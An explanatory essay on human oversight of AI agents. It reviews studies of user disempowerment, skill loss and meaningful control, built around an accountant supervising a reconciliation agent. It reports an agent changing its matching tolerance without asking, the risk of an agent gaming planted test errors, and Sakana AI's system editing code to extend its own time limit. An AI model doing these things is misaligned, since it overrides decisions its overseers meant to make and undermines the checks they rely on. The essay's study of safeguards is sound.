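On the common account, the person decides what is worth doing, but she may do so in name only and take the answer from an assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

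Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A Claude model rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Someone who regularly asks the assistant to settle questions of right and wrong would count as moderate, and someone who says she trusts only the assistant for ethical guidance would count as severe.

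Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was less common, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development.

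Some users asked for complete romantic messages, apparently sent them with little or no change, and came back for more. A few later regretted messages the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had acted against their values, and in 0.048%, signs that they had adopted distorted beliefs.

These are probably underestimates, since people who regret something may not go back and tell the chatbot. The researchers found no case in which someone's value judgments had demonstrably become distorted, but such cases would be especially hard to detect, because a person who has adopted the assistant's values may see nothing to complain about.

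The ratings are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard when there are only four levels. Two people picking levels at random would come that close 62.5% of the time (10 of the 16 possible combinations).

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Training models to win approval could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also accept that many people may want to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. A patient who follows her doctor's advice has still made a real decision if the treatment serves what she cares about.

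The rate for software was low, so this risk is probably small when the accountant asks for a script. It would be greater if she asked what to do about the branch manager, because many of the worrying conversations involved confident claims about what other people were thinking. If an assistant told her that the manager was clearly dishonest and drafted a complaint to head office, she could send it without having made up her own mind about him.

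### Losing the skill to check

The accountant has to recognise bad work to refuse it, and she probably learned to recognise it by reconciling ledgers herself. If the agent takes over that work, she may gradually lose the skill that makes her approval worth having. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about AI researchers, who could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to find errors. The argument is reasonable, but they don't offer measurements to support it.

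The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave, citing work by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on AI-assisted endoscopy (examining the inside of the body with a camera), report that doctors who repeatedly defer to the AI system's recommendations can become worse at diagnosis without it. Evidence about essay writing is less direct. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, cites a study by Kosmyna and colleagues for the claim that AI use leads to "neural under-engagement", but making less mental effort during a task is different from losing the ability to do it.

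There are also reasons to doubt that delegation does much harm. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can lose a skill without becoming less empowered. Few people who use satellite navigation can steer by the stars, but this seldom stops them from going where they want. Programmers stopped writing low-level machine instructions long ago, and can now build more complicated software that still does roughly what they intend. People may also gain a new skill. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants learned which advisers to trust once they had feedback.

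The comparison with navigation is less reassuring when someone's job is to catch the tool's mistakes. A sailor who is on board in case the satellite system fails does need to know how to navigate by the stars. The accountant is in the same position if her firm relies on her to find the agent's errors. The evidence so far makes skill loss a serious possibility for people like her, but doesn't show how large or fast it would be. Her firm could test for it by planting errors in a few pages every three months, having her check them by hand, and tracking whether she finds fewer over time.

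### Making the decision real

Passi and Singh studied how a computational biology laboratory tests AI agents. They conclude that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing, having control over it, and stepping in before a failure becomes serious. They call oversight without these "nominal". These requirements largely overlap with the conditions for meaningful human control, but Passi and Singh put more weight on whether the employer provides the time and authority for oversight.

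They also describe how a research paper may say only that its authors "removed outliers", which leaves out how they decided which measurements were errors. The word "reconciled" similarly leaves out the accountant's tolerance. Four practices would help her set that tolerance herself, and each has a drawback.

She can settle on the acceptance test before she sees any result. Suppose she takes a copy of last month's ledgers, makes ten payments three cents short, deletes one payment and enters another twice. A script that doesn't list all twelve problems fails, so she would reject the five-cent tolerance at once. The test gives her the kind of feedback that participants needed in the experiments on trust. It also makes her less able to persuade herself afterwards that she had wanted whatever the agent produced.

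This might take her an hour, and it protects her only against problems she has thought of. She would also have to keep the planted errors secret from the agent, which might otherwise write a script that finds those twelve and little else.

She can approve the plan and the outcome separately. Claude Code's Plan Mode lets the user edit and approve a whole plan before the agent acts, and Anthropic says users most want to exercise judgment at this level. Approving a plan would not have been enough in the ledger case, though, because the agent set the tolerance only after its first run had left 41 entries unmatched. She would also need to tell the agent to check with her before changing what counts as a match, and she would need to approve a list of the script's rules at the end.

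Waiting for her answer delays the work by seven hours if the agent asks a question at two in the morning and she reads it at nine. She should also limit how many questions reach her, since the testers had almost stopped catching dangerous commands after fifty requests.

She needs enough time and knowledge to refuse. Looking into the 29 small differences at two minutes each would take her about an hour, and she needs a manager who will accept late books if she finds something wrong. If the agent saves six hours a month and a proper check takes two, the real saving is four hours, and a firm that fills all six with other work leaves her no time to check. Her refusals are also worth tracking. If she hasn't refused anything for a year, either the agent is excellent or she has stopped looking, and planting a few errors would show whether she still checks.

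Finally, she needs the power to stop the work before it does harm. A stop button is little use while she is asleep, so at night the agent should work on a copy of the ledgers and send nothing to the branch or the suppliers until she releases the work. Some suppliers would be paid a day later as a result. The agent must also be unable to change these limits. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from Sakana AI that ran into a time limit during testing and tried to extend it by editing the code.

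Nobody could take this much care over every command. Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve each action, because that would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption, but the experiment with the testers supports its argument. The accountant can leave the file names and most of the commands to the agent and the automatic checker. She should spend her two hours on the tolerance, the rule for split payments, and anything the agent wants to send in her name.
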